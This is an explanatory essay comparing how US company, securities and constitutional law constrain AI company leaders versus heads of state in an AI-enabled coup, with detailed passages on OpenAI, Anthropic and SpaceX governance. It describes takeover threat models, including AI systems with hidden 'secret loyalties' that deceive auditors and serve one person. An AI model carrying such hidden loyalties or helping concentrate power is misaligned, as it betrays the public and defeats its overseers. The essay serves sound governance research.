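# Legal Accountability of AI Company Executives Compared with Heads of State

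## The claim, the people compared and the acts in question

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group relying on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers who study this danger most often name two groups that might attempt one, the leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI models and heads of state. The law treats these groups very differently. Under the ordinary law that covers any large business, shareholders can sue a chief executive, the board can dismiss them, regulators can fine them and a judge can send them to prison. Many heads of state have immunity, which bars courts from trying or penalising them for certain acts or while they hold office. They also have emergency powers, which are extra legal powers that a leader gains by declaring or responding to an emergency.

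The claim to judge is that company leaders are less likely than heads of state to seize power with AI because they answer to more law. This combines a comparison of legal rules, which lawyers can more or less settle, with a prediction about behaviour, which doesn't automatically follow from the comparison. A company leader might face many rules about accounts, advertising and mergers, none of which covers seizing power with AI. Or the rules might cover it, but nobody might be in a position to enforce them. Even a company leader whom the law restrains quite well could be more likely to seize power than a president, given much better access to the technology.

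Getting the comparison wrong matters because measures against one group can strengthen the other. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of increased government oversight of AI companies, which might make a power grab by a company harder and one by officials easier. Someone who thinks executives are the safer group will probably want less of that oversight.

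### The people compared

"AI company leader" means a chief executive, founder or controlling shareholder of a company that builds the most capable AI models. One person can be all three. Controlling shareholders are included because they have enough votes to choose the board and therefore who runs the company, whatever their own title.

"Head of state" is a looser label, used here for whoever holds top executive power, since that is what matters for a coup. It therefore includes prime ministers and chancellors, although strictly Britain's head of state is the monarch and Germany's is a president with mostly ceremonial duties. In China it means the leader of the Communist Party, whose power comes more from the party than from the state presidency. The strict meaning matters in the legal comparison, because a formal head of state often has protections that a prime minister lacks.

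Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) judged in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup were leaders of frontier (that is, the most advanced) AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that such a coup could happen in an established democracy. They wrote the report for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. This comparison leaves out military officials because they answer to military law and a chain of command.

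Their argument starts from the premise that, without AI, even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to obey. In October 1973 the two most senior officials of the US Justice Department gave up their posts rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The next in line did carry it out, so refusal can slow a leader but does not always stop him. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, point out that heads of state have historically depended on generals, intelligence services and senior officials, while company leaders have depended on boards and senior executives. If AI systems did these people's work and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need their support. In the extreme case, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), almost all global power could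 end up with a single country, a single company or even one person. That is speculative, but it explains why the list includes chief executives as well as generals and politicians.

At least one company leader agrees that he belongs in this comparison. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, felt "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in his industry, which he said had happened "almost by accident". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his warning that AI companies are the "next tier of risk" and that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny". Amodei ranked authoritarian governments as a greater risk than companies, which suits a company leader, but he did not have to mention his own industry.

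### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI would make a coup easier.

Under *singular loyalty*, leaders replace soldiers, officials or staff with AI systems that openly obey one person. The loyalty of these systems depends on how their makers train them, so a leader does not have to earn and keep it as with people. The danger is greatest in the armed forces, where a powerful head of state could push for systems that put the leader's commands first.

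*Secret loyalty* is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group against the system's stated purpose. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, but it could also be a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary.

*Exclusive access* means that a few people keep for themselves AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as strategy, persuasion, weapons design or cyber attack. Company leaders start close to this position because their companies build the models. A head of state would have to take over development or demand access.

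All three factors depend on AI much more capable than anything that existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote. By 2026 some readers thought one of them had arrived. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given its Mythos model, which was unusually strong at cyber attack and defence, to a limited set of organisations so that they could strengthen their defences before a wider release. *The coup that arrived early*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as exclusive access in the sense Davidson and colleagues use, though without bad intent on Anthropic's part. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Anthropic with helping defenders but objects that a few private actors now decide who gets strategically important technology.

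"Coup" is much too strong a word for a scheme that gave outsiders access to the model. Still, the example shows that because a company may generally choose its customers, a concentration of access that looks alarming can arise without anyone breaking the law.

### Means, motive and opportunity

A common way to compare suspects is to ask whether each had the means, motive and opportunity to commit the crime. This also works for coups, and it shows where the law matters.

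A company leader's means are AI systems, computing power and money. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system that matched human experts. A head of state's means are soldiers, police, taxes and legal authority. In a war or a pandemic, emergency powers could let a head of state deploy AI quickly, with little oversight from the legislature or the public. Governments also often hold ordinary legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them to the full, including for selective prosecution of opponents. So the law constrains a head of state but also gives them power they can use against others. Company leaders have no close equivalent, and this is probably the best argument for the claim.

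Motive is less clear, and Davidson and colleagues do not estimate how many leaders would want to seize power. The reasons they list are personal aggrandisement, devotion to an ideology, and a belief that not seizing power would lead to something worse, such as a global catastrophe. They think the most plausible story begins with someone who wants only a moderate amount of extra power. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson said he expected company leaders to want that much. He gave the example of Elon Musk, who he said had altered the prompts of the chatbot Grok so that it promoted political views Musk liked. Davidson was much less sure that any of them would go on to do something egregious. Expected punishment should weaken motive, but how much depends on the evidence on deterrence, and a plotter who expects to control the courts may disregard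 punishment altogether.

Opportunity depends on whether boards, auditors, legislators, judges, rival companies and staff can say no. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many potential usurpers would act only if they happened to be in a position to succeed. If that is right, outside checks do a great deal of good even when a determined leader could get round them.

Some of the evidence on checks counts against the claim. Davidson told AXRP that in practice there are few effective checks on the chief executives of AI companies, which weakens any inference of safety from the amount of company law. Heads of state in mature democracies, by contrast, face checks with a long record. According to 80,000 Hours, coups almost never happen in such countries, and a slide all the way to dictatorship is rare. Davidson considers mature democracies robust against military coups but much less robust against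 leaders who dismantle the limits on their own office, citing Hungary and Venezuela. The long record may also be a poor guide. Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that checks and balances developed over centuries at human speed and may not work at the speed of AI.

Another reason to be careful with the record is that checks depend partly on what people expect of one another. Davidson takes this point from Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup try to end up on the winning side. While everyone expects the law to hold, a plotter correctly expects arrest. But a plotter who convinces the army that the outcome is already decided may need only a minority of the troops, because nobody in the majority knows that the others also object. Legal accountability has the same weakness, so it can look solid for decades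 and then collapse quickly.

None of this is enough to rank the two groups yet. Davidson sees considerations on both sides. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the figure "very made up".

### Four questions to ask of any act

Law is one of the things that could correct a dangerous concentration of power before it becomes permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes the general point that the consequences of concentrated AI depend on accountability, contestable decisions and institutional constraints, and that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why the available correction mechanisms would fail. But "accountability" is a vague word, and people use it for anything from a prison sentence to a bad week in the newspapers. Legal accountability here means the answers to four questions about a particular act:

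1. Is the act forbidden?
2. Does the penalty fall on the person? *Personal liability* is a legal penalty that falls on the individual. *Corporate liability* falls on the company.
3. Who can bring the case? An *enforcer* is anyone who can start one: a prosecutor, a regulator, a state attorney general, a shareholder or a foreign authority.
4. Can the accused stop it? They might do so by claiming immunity, dismissing the prosecutor, granting a pardon or changing the law.

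Theft shows how the questions work together. A chief executive who steals company money commits a crime and personally faces prison. A public prosecutor can bring the case, and the chief executive cannot dismiss that prosecutor. A head of state who steals public money commits much the same crime on paper. But in many countries no court can try a sitting head of state, the prosecutors report to a minister the head of state appointed, and a friendly legislature can rewrite the rules. Question 1 has the same answer for both people, but that answer helps very little in predicting what will happen to them.

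With AI, even question 1 is hard to answer. Davidson and colleagues warn that some acts that would help a coup, such as building a secret loyalty into a system, may not be technically illegal. Singular loyalty may be lawful too. Davidson told AXRP that current US law might well permit military robots that simply follow the commander in chief's instructions.

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes two hypothetical scenarios that are dangerous but in which it is hard to identify a crime. In one, a popular president announces AI systems throughout the executive branch that will prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the judiciary, under pressure, lets the plan go ahead. In the other, engineers at an AI company ask for ethical limits on a system that will replace senior engineers. Management refuses, saying that limits would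 hurt productivity, so the system will follow any legal instruction. In either case, a prosecutor who waited for a clear crime would be too late to prevent the danger.

### Six test acts

Abstract comparisons of "executives" and "presidents" tend to be inconclusive, so it helps to ask the four questions about each of a small, fixed set of acts. The six acts used here are deliberately general.

1. *Having an AI system covertly favour one person.* This is secret loyalty in its simplest form. If no rule forbids the thing itself, the law has to reach it through the deceit or through a broken duty to someone.
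2. *Reserving the strongest AI system for oneself.* Davidson and colleagues expect that a chief executive or official would justify this on grounds of security or productivity, and sometimes the justification would be true.
3. *Misleading a board, investors or regulators about either of these.* A lie is often easier to punish than what it hides.
4. *Placing armed AI systems under one person's orders.* A head of state can point to existing authority over the armed forces. A company leader has no such authority to point to.
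5. *Ruling by emergency decree or postponing an election.* Only someone in office can do this, and many constitutions allow some version of it, so legality depends on the details.
6. *Using force to gain or keep office.* The law forbids this practically everywhere, and the doubt is whether anyone would still be able to enforce it afterwards.

The list has to include the less visible acts because many seizures of power have no obvious date. A military coup usually has one, because officers take the key buildings and announce that they have won. A *self-coup*, which Davidson calls an "executive coup", is a seizure of unlawful extra power by a leader already in office, and it can take years. The leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and passes laws that centralise power until no checks remain. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for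 decades in the twentieth century but which most observers called authoritarian by 2020. A court couldn't leave open when the coup happened, as historians can, because courts try particular people for particular acts.

The order of the acts also matters. Once someone has taken power by force, the criminal law against using force has probably stopped working, at least while they hold power. The acts near the top of the list come earlier, while prosecutors and judges are still in office, but they are also the acts that the law least clearly forbids. A company leader would be well placed to do most of these, whereas only heads of state can issue emergency decrees. The two groups therefore don't face the same law for the same conduct, and a fair comparison has to examine how the law treats the acts each could actually attempt.

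### Common mistakes

Comparisons of this kind go wrong in three ways above all.

A company's liability is separate from that of the people who run it. When a regulator fines a company, the shareholders bear the loss. The chief executive may lose some wealth, or the job if the board is angry enough, but doesn't go to prison because of the fine. A founder who chooses the board may not even fear losing the job. Similarly, a court can strike down a head of state's decree without penalizing the head of state, who, like the executive, is then free to try again.

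People also count laws without considering whether they would be enforced. A statute has no effect if the only official who could use it won't, or doesn't know there is anything to investigate. The official may well not know, since 80,000 Hours expects that people seeking power inside AI companies and governments would have reasons to hide what they were doing, and Davidson and colleagues worry that outside auditors with weaker AI than the company's own would miss a secret loyalty. Federal prosecutors in the United States also belong to a department whose head the president appoints and can dismiss, so some of the strongest laws over company leaders are enforced by people who answer to the president, the other possible suspect.

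Finally, conclusions about American law may not hold elsewhere. The United States is the main case because most of the leading AI companies are there, but immunities, emergency powers and the independence of prosecutors vary widely between countries. Some legal systems let courts try a sitting leader, and others protect even former ones. In an autocracy the comparison may change altogether. Davidson told AXRP that countries such as China and Russia are at very large risk of an AI-assisted executive coup, because their leaders have already done half the work or more. In such a country, the ruler may control company leaders very tightly but is subject to hardly any law.

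## Start with the duties executives owe their company

A chief executive who secretly trained the company's AI to serve them personally might not break any criminal statute, but would almost certainly breach a duty to the company. Directors and officers have *fiduciary duties* to act with care and in the company's interest instead of their own. Judges developed these duties case by case, so they can apply them to a new kind of disloyalty without waiting for a legislature. But executives owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, so members of the public, who would lose most from a coup, generally can't sue over them.

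In the United States, these duties are governed by the law of the state where a company chooses to register, even if its offices are elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are registered in Delaware. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is registered in Texas.

### Care, loyalty and oversight

Under the *duty of care*, directors and officers must inform themselves properly before making a decision. The *business judgment rule* makes this standard easier to meet than it sounds. Judges presume that directors who had no personal stake in a decision made it on proper information, in good faith and in the honest belief that it would help the company. A shareholder has to overturn that presumption, usually by proving gross negligence. If an AI company's board reads a report from its security staff, holds a couple of meetings and then keeps its best model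 for internal use, the directors are very unlikely to be held liable, even if the decision turns out terribly.

Grossly careless directors rarely pay damages either. Since 1986 Delaware has let companies adopt *exculpation clauses*, charter terms that free directors from paying damages for breaching their duty of care. In 2022 it extended this option to senior officers, but only for claims that shareholders bring on their own behalf, so an officer still has to pay if the company wins a claim against them. These clauses cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law.

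The *duty of loyalty* is therefore the one more likely to lead to liability. A leader breaches it by taking company property, making the company sign an unfair deal with them, or harming the company on purpose. When a leader stands on both sides of a deal, judges have traditionally set aside the business judgment rule and required the leader to prove "entire fairness", meaning that both the bargaining and the price were fair.

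The duty of oversight grew out of the duty of loyalty. Shareholders of Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid heavily over illegal payments to doctors, sued its directors for failing to notice them. In 1996 Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialist business court whose judges sit without a jury, used the case to explain what directors have to do. Under the current *Caremark test*, a plaintiff must show either that the directors set up no system at all for learning about serious legal risks, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. A bad system alone is not a breach. William Allen, the judge in the case, thought this was possibly the hardest theory in company law to win on.

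Some shareholder suits against directors survive a motion to dismiss. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people, because the board had no process for hearing about food safety. An AI company's board might be vulnerable to a similar suit if it had no way to hear about tampering with its models, but probably not if it had a safety committee that looked for tampering and missed it.

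In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held, in a case about McDonald's, that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. An officer has to gather information about their own area and report warning signs upwards, and a chief executive's area is the whole company. At an AI company, a head of security who found a secret loyalty and deliberately kept it from the board could therefore be personally liable. The same court dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors that March because they had responded to the problem once they knew about it.

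### How a derivative suit works

When leaders harm a company, the company itself has the right to sue them, which is awkward because the leaders decide whether it sues. A *derivative suit* gets round this by letting a shareholder sue on the company's behalf. In Delaware it goes roughly like this:

1. The shareholder must have owned shares at the time of the wrong and must keep them during the case.
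2. The shareholder usually asks to inspect the company's records, because the complaint needs detailed facts before the court will order anyone to hand over evidence.
3. The shareholder must either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. To show futility, they must give the court reason to doubt that at least half of the directors could judge the matter impartially.
4. If the suit survives, the board can appoint a committee of independent directors, who investigate and may ask the court to end the case.
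5. The parties settle or go to trial. Any money goes to the company, and insurers often pay it.

Most failures happen at the third step. The current test for futility comes from a 2021 decision about a plan, later abandoned, that Mark Zuckerberg had backed. It would have created new Facebook shares so that he could give away most of his stock and keep control. The pension fund that sued lost because too few of the directors were compromised in the way the court required. Friendship with a founder or admiration for one doesn't normally compromise a director in that way.

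The second step is probably harder in the cases that matter here. A shareholder who suspects the company overpaid for a purchase can look for the price in the board's papers, but nobody who builds a secret loyalty into a model will record it there. A suit over a secret loyalty would almost certainly have to start from a whistleblower or an outside audit.

### Which test acts are disloyal

An executive who has the company's AI secretly favour the chief executive clearly breaches the duty of loyalty, because this uses company property for private benefit and hides it from the board. It is still a breach if the AI favours a president or a political party, because an officer acting in good faith doesn't deceive the board about what the company is building. Misleading the board is a breach even when no AI is involved, and so is knowingly misleading shareholders. Lying to regulators is also a breach,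 since Delaware judges treat deliberately making a company break the law as disloyal even when the company profits.

Whether an executive may reserve the company's strongest AI system for themselves depends on their reason and on who agreed. An executive who privately uses it to gain wealth or power breaches the duty of loyalty. One who persuades an honest board that only a small trusted group should have access, perhaps with a good security argument, is protected by the business judgment rule. Outsiders might be unable to tell the two cases apart for a year or more.

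Leaders who had their company put armed AI systems under its chief executive's orders would breach their duties to it, because they would be making it break criminal law. But if the company lawfully sold such systems to a government, which then put them under one person's orders, it would only be fulfilling a contract. These duties don't cover a head of state's emergency decrees or postponed elections, since a head of state owes no duty to shareholders. An executive who used force to gain office would be disloyal to the company as well as committing treason, though a claim under company law seems unlikely.

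So the duty of loyalty covers an executive's own plot fairly well, but it barely applies to an executive who openly helps a head of state with a plot, provided the work is legal or arguably legal.

### What a court could order in time

Damages would come years too late to stop an executive who was trying to take over a country. A Tesla shareholder sued in 2018 over Musk's enormous pay package. The Court of Chancery cancelled the package in January 2024, and in December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored it and awarded one dollar in nominal damages. The case took seven years, which is fairly normal for a dispute over money.

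An injunction is more promising. The Court of Chancery can issue a temporary order within days and hold a full trial within months if it has to. When Twitter sued Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, the court set the trial for October. In an AI case, it could forbid the release of a model, order staff to preserve training records, or perhaps let an independent expert inspect the system. The plaintiff would have to show that they would probably win and that waiting would do irreparable harm, which again requires evidence. Anyone who defied the order would face fines or jail for contempt.

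Judges can also remove a director, but only in a separate case after a felony conviction or an earlier judgment of disloyalty. A board can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon without having to prove anything. In practice, dismissal by the board is the remedy most likely to come in time, so who controls the board matters a great deal.

### Looser duties in Delaware

In March 2025, Delaware made it easier for controlling shareholders to make deals with their own companies by passing Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). The law firm Klehr Harrison (2026) traces the change to rulings such as *In re Match Group*, which had widened the use of the entire fairness test.

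*Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*, by Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, explains that SB 21 protects a controlling shareholder's deal with the company from fiduciary claims if either a committee with at least two disinterested directors or a majority of the disinterested minority shareholders approves it. Whichever group approves the deal must be fully informed, and a committee must also act in good faith. Only deals that take the company private need both approvals. If a deal qualifies, a court cannot award damages or "equitable relief", which includes injunctions. SB 21 also narrowed the records that shareholders can inspect.

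Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in the energy company Clearway, challenged the statute in a derivative suit alleging that Clearway had overpaid in a $117 million purchase (Mondaq, 2026) from its controlling shareholder. He argued that SB 21 took away powers that Delaware's constitution gives the Court of Chancery, and that it wiped out claims people already had. On 27 February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. It reasoned that judges could still hear such claims and that nobody has a vested right to the old law continuing. The new rules also apply to earlier deals, unless a case was already pending on 17 February 2025 (Cooley, 2026).

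*Open for Business* (Bell et al., 2026) groups the ruling with other recent decisions that protect Delaware's pro-business reputation while companies threaten to leave. That seems right, and it means further loosening is more likely than a reversal.

SB 21's effect depends on the act. It does not protect a secret loyalty, because the committee must be informed about what it approves, but it could protect an exclusive licence. Suppose an AI company's controlling shareholder also owned a defence contractor and wanted the strongest model for that business alone. If two honest directors approved the licence, no shareholder could get an injunction against it on fiduciary grounds. The older law would have offered only limited help, because a judge would have asked whether the company got a fair price, not whether the licence endangered the country.

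### SpaceX, in numbers

SpaceX is the extreme case of founder control. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for selling shares to the public, SpaceX is a Texas corporation and has owned xAI since 2 February 2026. It therefore already owned a frontier AI company, as well as a rocket and satellite business, when it offered its shares.

SpaceX has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. investingLive (2026) reports that Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B. Those holdings gave him 85.1% of the votes, which implies that Class B carries nearly 90% of all votes. The arithmetic is:

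(0.895 × 93.6%) + (0.105 × 12.3%) ≈ 85.1%

If every other shareholder voted against Musk, they would have 14.9% of the vote. Selling new Class A shares to the public lowers his share of the vote a little but doesn't affect his control much, because the Class B holders elect a majority of the board by themselves.

Musk can lose his posts as SpaceX's chief executive, chairman and director only if holders of a majority of Class B votes approve, under a clause reproduced in full in *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that three public pension investors complained in a letter that he could be fired only if he voted against himself. SpaceX also does not need a board with an independent majority, because stock exchange rules exempt a "controlled company" from that requirement.

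That leaves the courts. In *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026), law professor Carliss Chatman describes a 2025 Texas statute, Senate Bill 29, that lets companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before bringing a derivative suit. At SpaceX's valuation of $1.77 trillion, 3% is about $53 billion. A pension fund with $1 billion of SpaceX stock would have less than a fiftieth of that. The statute also strengthens the presumption in favour of directors and officers and narrows shareholders' rights to inspect records.

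SpaceX's terms also require shareholders to bring claims in arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury. In September 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US share sales, announced that a clause requiring arbitration of federal securities claims would not by itself hold up a company's listing. As Chatman points out, the SEC didn't decide whether every such clause is enforceable. Arbitration usually happens in private, so the public might learn very little about what a leader had done, even if a claim succeeded.

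A Texas executive still owes a duty of loyalty to the company. Building a secret loyalty into xAI's models would presumably breach that duty, but hardly anyone could sue over it.

### Who can dismiss the leader

The other leading companies range from Meta, where the founder is nearly as secure as Musk, to OpenAI, where a nonprofit picks the board.

| Company | Leader | Who chooses the board | Could the board remove the leader? |
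|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Yes, though Altman also sits on the Foundation's board |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | A trust chooses most directors, and the co-founders normally decide the rest | Yes, if the trust's directors agree |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | On paper, but he could replace the directors |
| Google (Alphabet) | Sundar Pichai | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders, with just over half the votes between them | Yes, if the founders accept it |
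| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | Musk | No, only the Class B shareholders could |

The chief executive and the controlling shareholder need separate treatment because they can be different people, as they are at Google. Sundar Pichai answers to a board that can remove him, but Larry Page and Sergey Brin have enough votes to replace that board if they agree with each other.

### Altman's five days out of office

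On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which then controlled the company, used its power to dismiss Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors could do this without going to court, holding a shareholder vote or proving their claim. Altman had no controlling block of shares that he could have used to stop them.

Within days of Sam Altman's dismissal, Microsoft, the biggest investor, offered him a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him unless the directors resigned. Many of the staff stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that his departure put in doubt. On 21 November OpenAI announced a deal for his return, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A law firm's review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and concluded that his conduct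 hadn't required it.

The board had full legal power but failed because the people needed to run the company refused to go along. Staff could also have deserted a leader they thought dangerous. Either threat would have little effect once AI systems did most of the staff's work.

### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, had the power to object. They let it go ahead on terms that bear directly on who controls the leader:

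- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety and security committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must have no seat on the company's board.
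- The company must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

These are stronger than the duties in ordinary company law, especially the rule that directors ignore profit when safety is at stake. Their weakness is that nearly the same people sat on both boards when the deal closed, so the Foundation was mostly supervising itself. Two outside directors can ask awkward questions and keep records, but they can't outvote the rest.

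### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board through a special class of shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees, including the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and one empty seat.

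A second special share belongs to a company that the seven co-founders jointly own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to the prospectus, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". No single founder controls the share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

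On paper, Amodei is much easier to remove than Musk or Zuckerberg, because the trust could install new directors, who could dismiss him. This is less certain in practice, for several reasons.

Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). To address a problem, they must learn of it, choose directors who take it seriously, and wait for those directors to act.

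The founders may also be able to overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees hold their own class of shares, which carries votes on limited matters. If this reading is right, the trust could more easily restrain a leader who had lost the staff's support than one who still had it, as Altman did.

The trust can also lose its board majority through a vacancy. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board, but in May one of them resigned. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) worked out from the company's charter that this left three trust appointees and three other directors, with Amodei holding the casting vote except where he had a conflict of interest. The seat was still empty on 7 October. Amodei would surely have had a conflict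 in a vote on his own job, but on other matters the trust had been without a majority for months.

Loops also complained that the trust's founding agreement wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't tell how the trust might end. Even so, the trust is a real check, and Meta and SpaceX have nothing like it.

### For and against founder control

Founders' defenders argue that a leader who can't lose the job can think further ahead. Investors may push an AI company to release a model early or sell to a dubious customer, and a secure founder can refuse. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes Anthropic's structure as insulation from such pressure. Once most of the founders have gone, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers.

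They also have some evidence on returns. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies listing with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But investors accept weak voting rights mainly from companies they are eager to own, so the figures don't prove that founder control caused the gains. Shareholder returns also don't show whether a founder is a danger to anyone else.

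Chatman argues from consent. US securities law requires companies to disclose risky terms, and generally lets people buy once they know. She concedes that the argument is weaker for pension and index funds, which may hold SpaceX just because it is large.

Bebchuk and Kastiel argue in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* that investors who believe in Musk's ability have reason to worry. Someone who is brilliant at making a company valuable may still take too much of the value for himself, and SpaceX's charter lets Musk keep business opportunities that come to the company. He may decline with age, and control could pass to heirs whom the prospectus doesn't name. He could also sell most of his shares and stay in charge, and he isn't required to give SpaceX any particular amount of his time.

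Their criticism is about investors losing money, but the points about heirs and about leaders selling their shares apply more strongly to a coup. A person who keeps control of a frontier AI company after cashing out has less to lose if the company collapses. This weakens the fear of financial ruin from a scandal, which ordinarily helps restrain company leaders. Anthropic's founders could in principle keep control after cashing out too, though only as a group. Their special share carries no economic rights, and they can keep it after giving away most of their stock.

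The best argument for entrenchment is that it might keep someone worse from gaining control of the company, such as a government that pressured a pliable board. I don't think that argument can be dismissed, but entrenchment makes public safety depend on one founder's character. Fiduciary law exists because people thought it was a bad idea to rely on one person's character, even when only money was at stake.

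### Musk v. Altman

Musk has also been the plaintiff in a governance dispute. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it tens of millions of dollars and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI and others in federal court in California, alleging that they had turned a charity into a vehicle for private profit. He had no shares that would let him bring a derivative suit, so he sued as a donor. The main claims at trial were breach of charitable trust, meaning misuse of assets given for a public purpose, and unjust enrichment. He sought Altman's removal, among other remedies.

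Former directors testified that Altman had misled them (Fortune, 2026), but on 18 May 2026 the jury found against Musk because it decided he had waited too long to sue. The verdict left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

Musk was unusually well equipped for a private plaintiff, with great wealth, inside knowledge and a personal grudge. He also owned a competitor, which gave people reason to doubt that he was suing on the public's behalf. If even he loses because he sued too late, other donors are unlikely to do better, and enforcing a charity's mission falls mostly to its own directors and state attorneys general.

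Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can also sue its directors for failing to weigh the company's public purpose properly. To do so, they must own 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. An Anthropic shareholder therefore needs a tiny fraction of the $53 billion stake that a SpaceX shareholder might need to bring a derivative suit. But the directors win if their decision was informed, disinterested and one that a sensible person could approve. The people the public purpose is meant to benefit can't sue under the statute unless they own enough shares.

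## Add securities and antitrust law

Derivative suits often fail because the shareholder owns too little stock or can't show that the board is compromised. Under federal securities law, investors who bought shares because of a lie can sue the liar themselves, without owning a minimum stake or asking the board first. Texas has weakened derivative suits but can't weaken this federal claim, although SpaceX's arbitration clause would move it out of court.

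### What counts as securities fraud

The main US prohibition is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942. It applies to any person, so an executive can be a defendant as easily as a company can. It forbids untrue statements of material fact and also omissions that make other statements misleading, provided they occur "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security", as the text in FindLaw's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* puts it. An investor who sues has to prove five main things:

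1. *A false or misleading statement.* Silence alone isn't enough. In a 2024 case about the infrastructure company Macquarie, the Supreme Court held that an omission counts only if it makes something the company did say misleading.
2. *Materiality.* A reasonable investor would probably have thought the fact important.
3. *Intent.* The speaker knew the statement was false or, in most courts, was reckless about it.
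4. *Reliance.* The investor acted on the statement. For widely traded shares, judges presume this, because the market price reflects what companies say publicly.
5. *Loss.* The share price fell because the truth came out.

The SEC can bring its own case without proving reliance or loss. It can ask a judge for fines, repayment of profits and an order that bars someone from running a listed company. If the violation was wilful, federal prosecutors can seek up to 20 years in prison.

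In practice, powerful leaders have often faced light consequences. In August 2018, Elon Musk tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The SEC sued, and within two months he agreed to pay $20 million and give up Tesla's chairmanship for three years, but he remained chief executive. In 2023, a jury in a separate investor lawsuit found him not liable. The SEC acted against him personally and much faster than any shareholder could have, but $20 million was a trivial sum for him.

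### Anthropic's prospectus

Before a company can sell shares to the public, it must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a material falsehood in that statement. They can sue anyone who signed it or was a director, as well as the company and the banks that sold the shares.

Section 11 is much harsher than Rule 10b-5. Buyers don't have to prove intent and usually don't have to prove reliance. The company has almost no defence if the statement was materially false. Directors and officers can avoid liability only by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true, whereas the business judgment rule presumes that they acted in good faith and on an informed basis.

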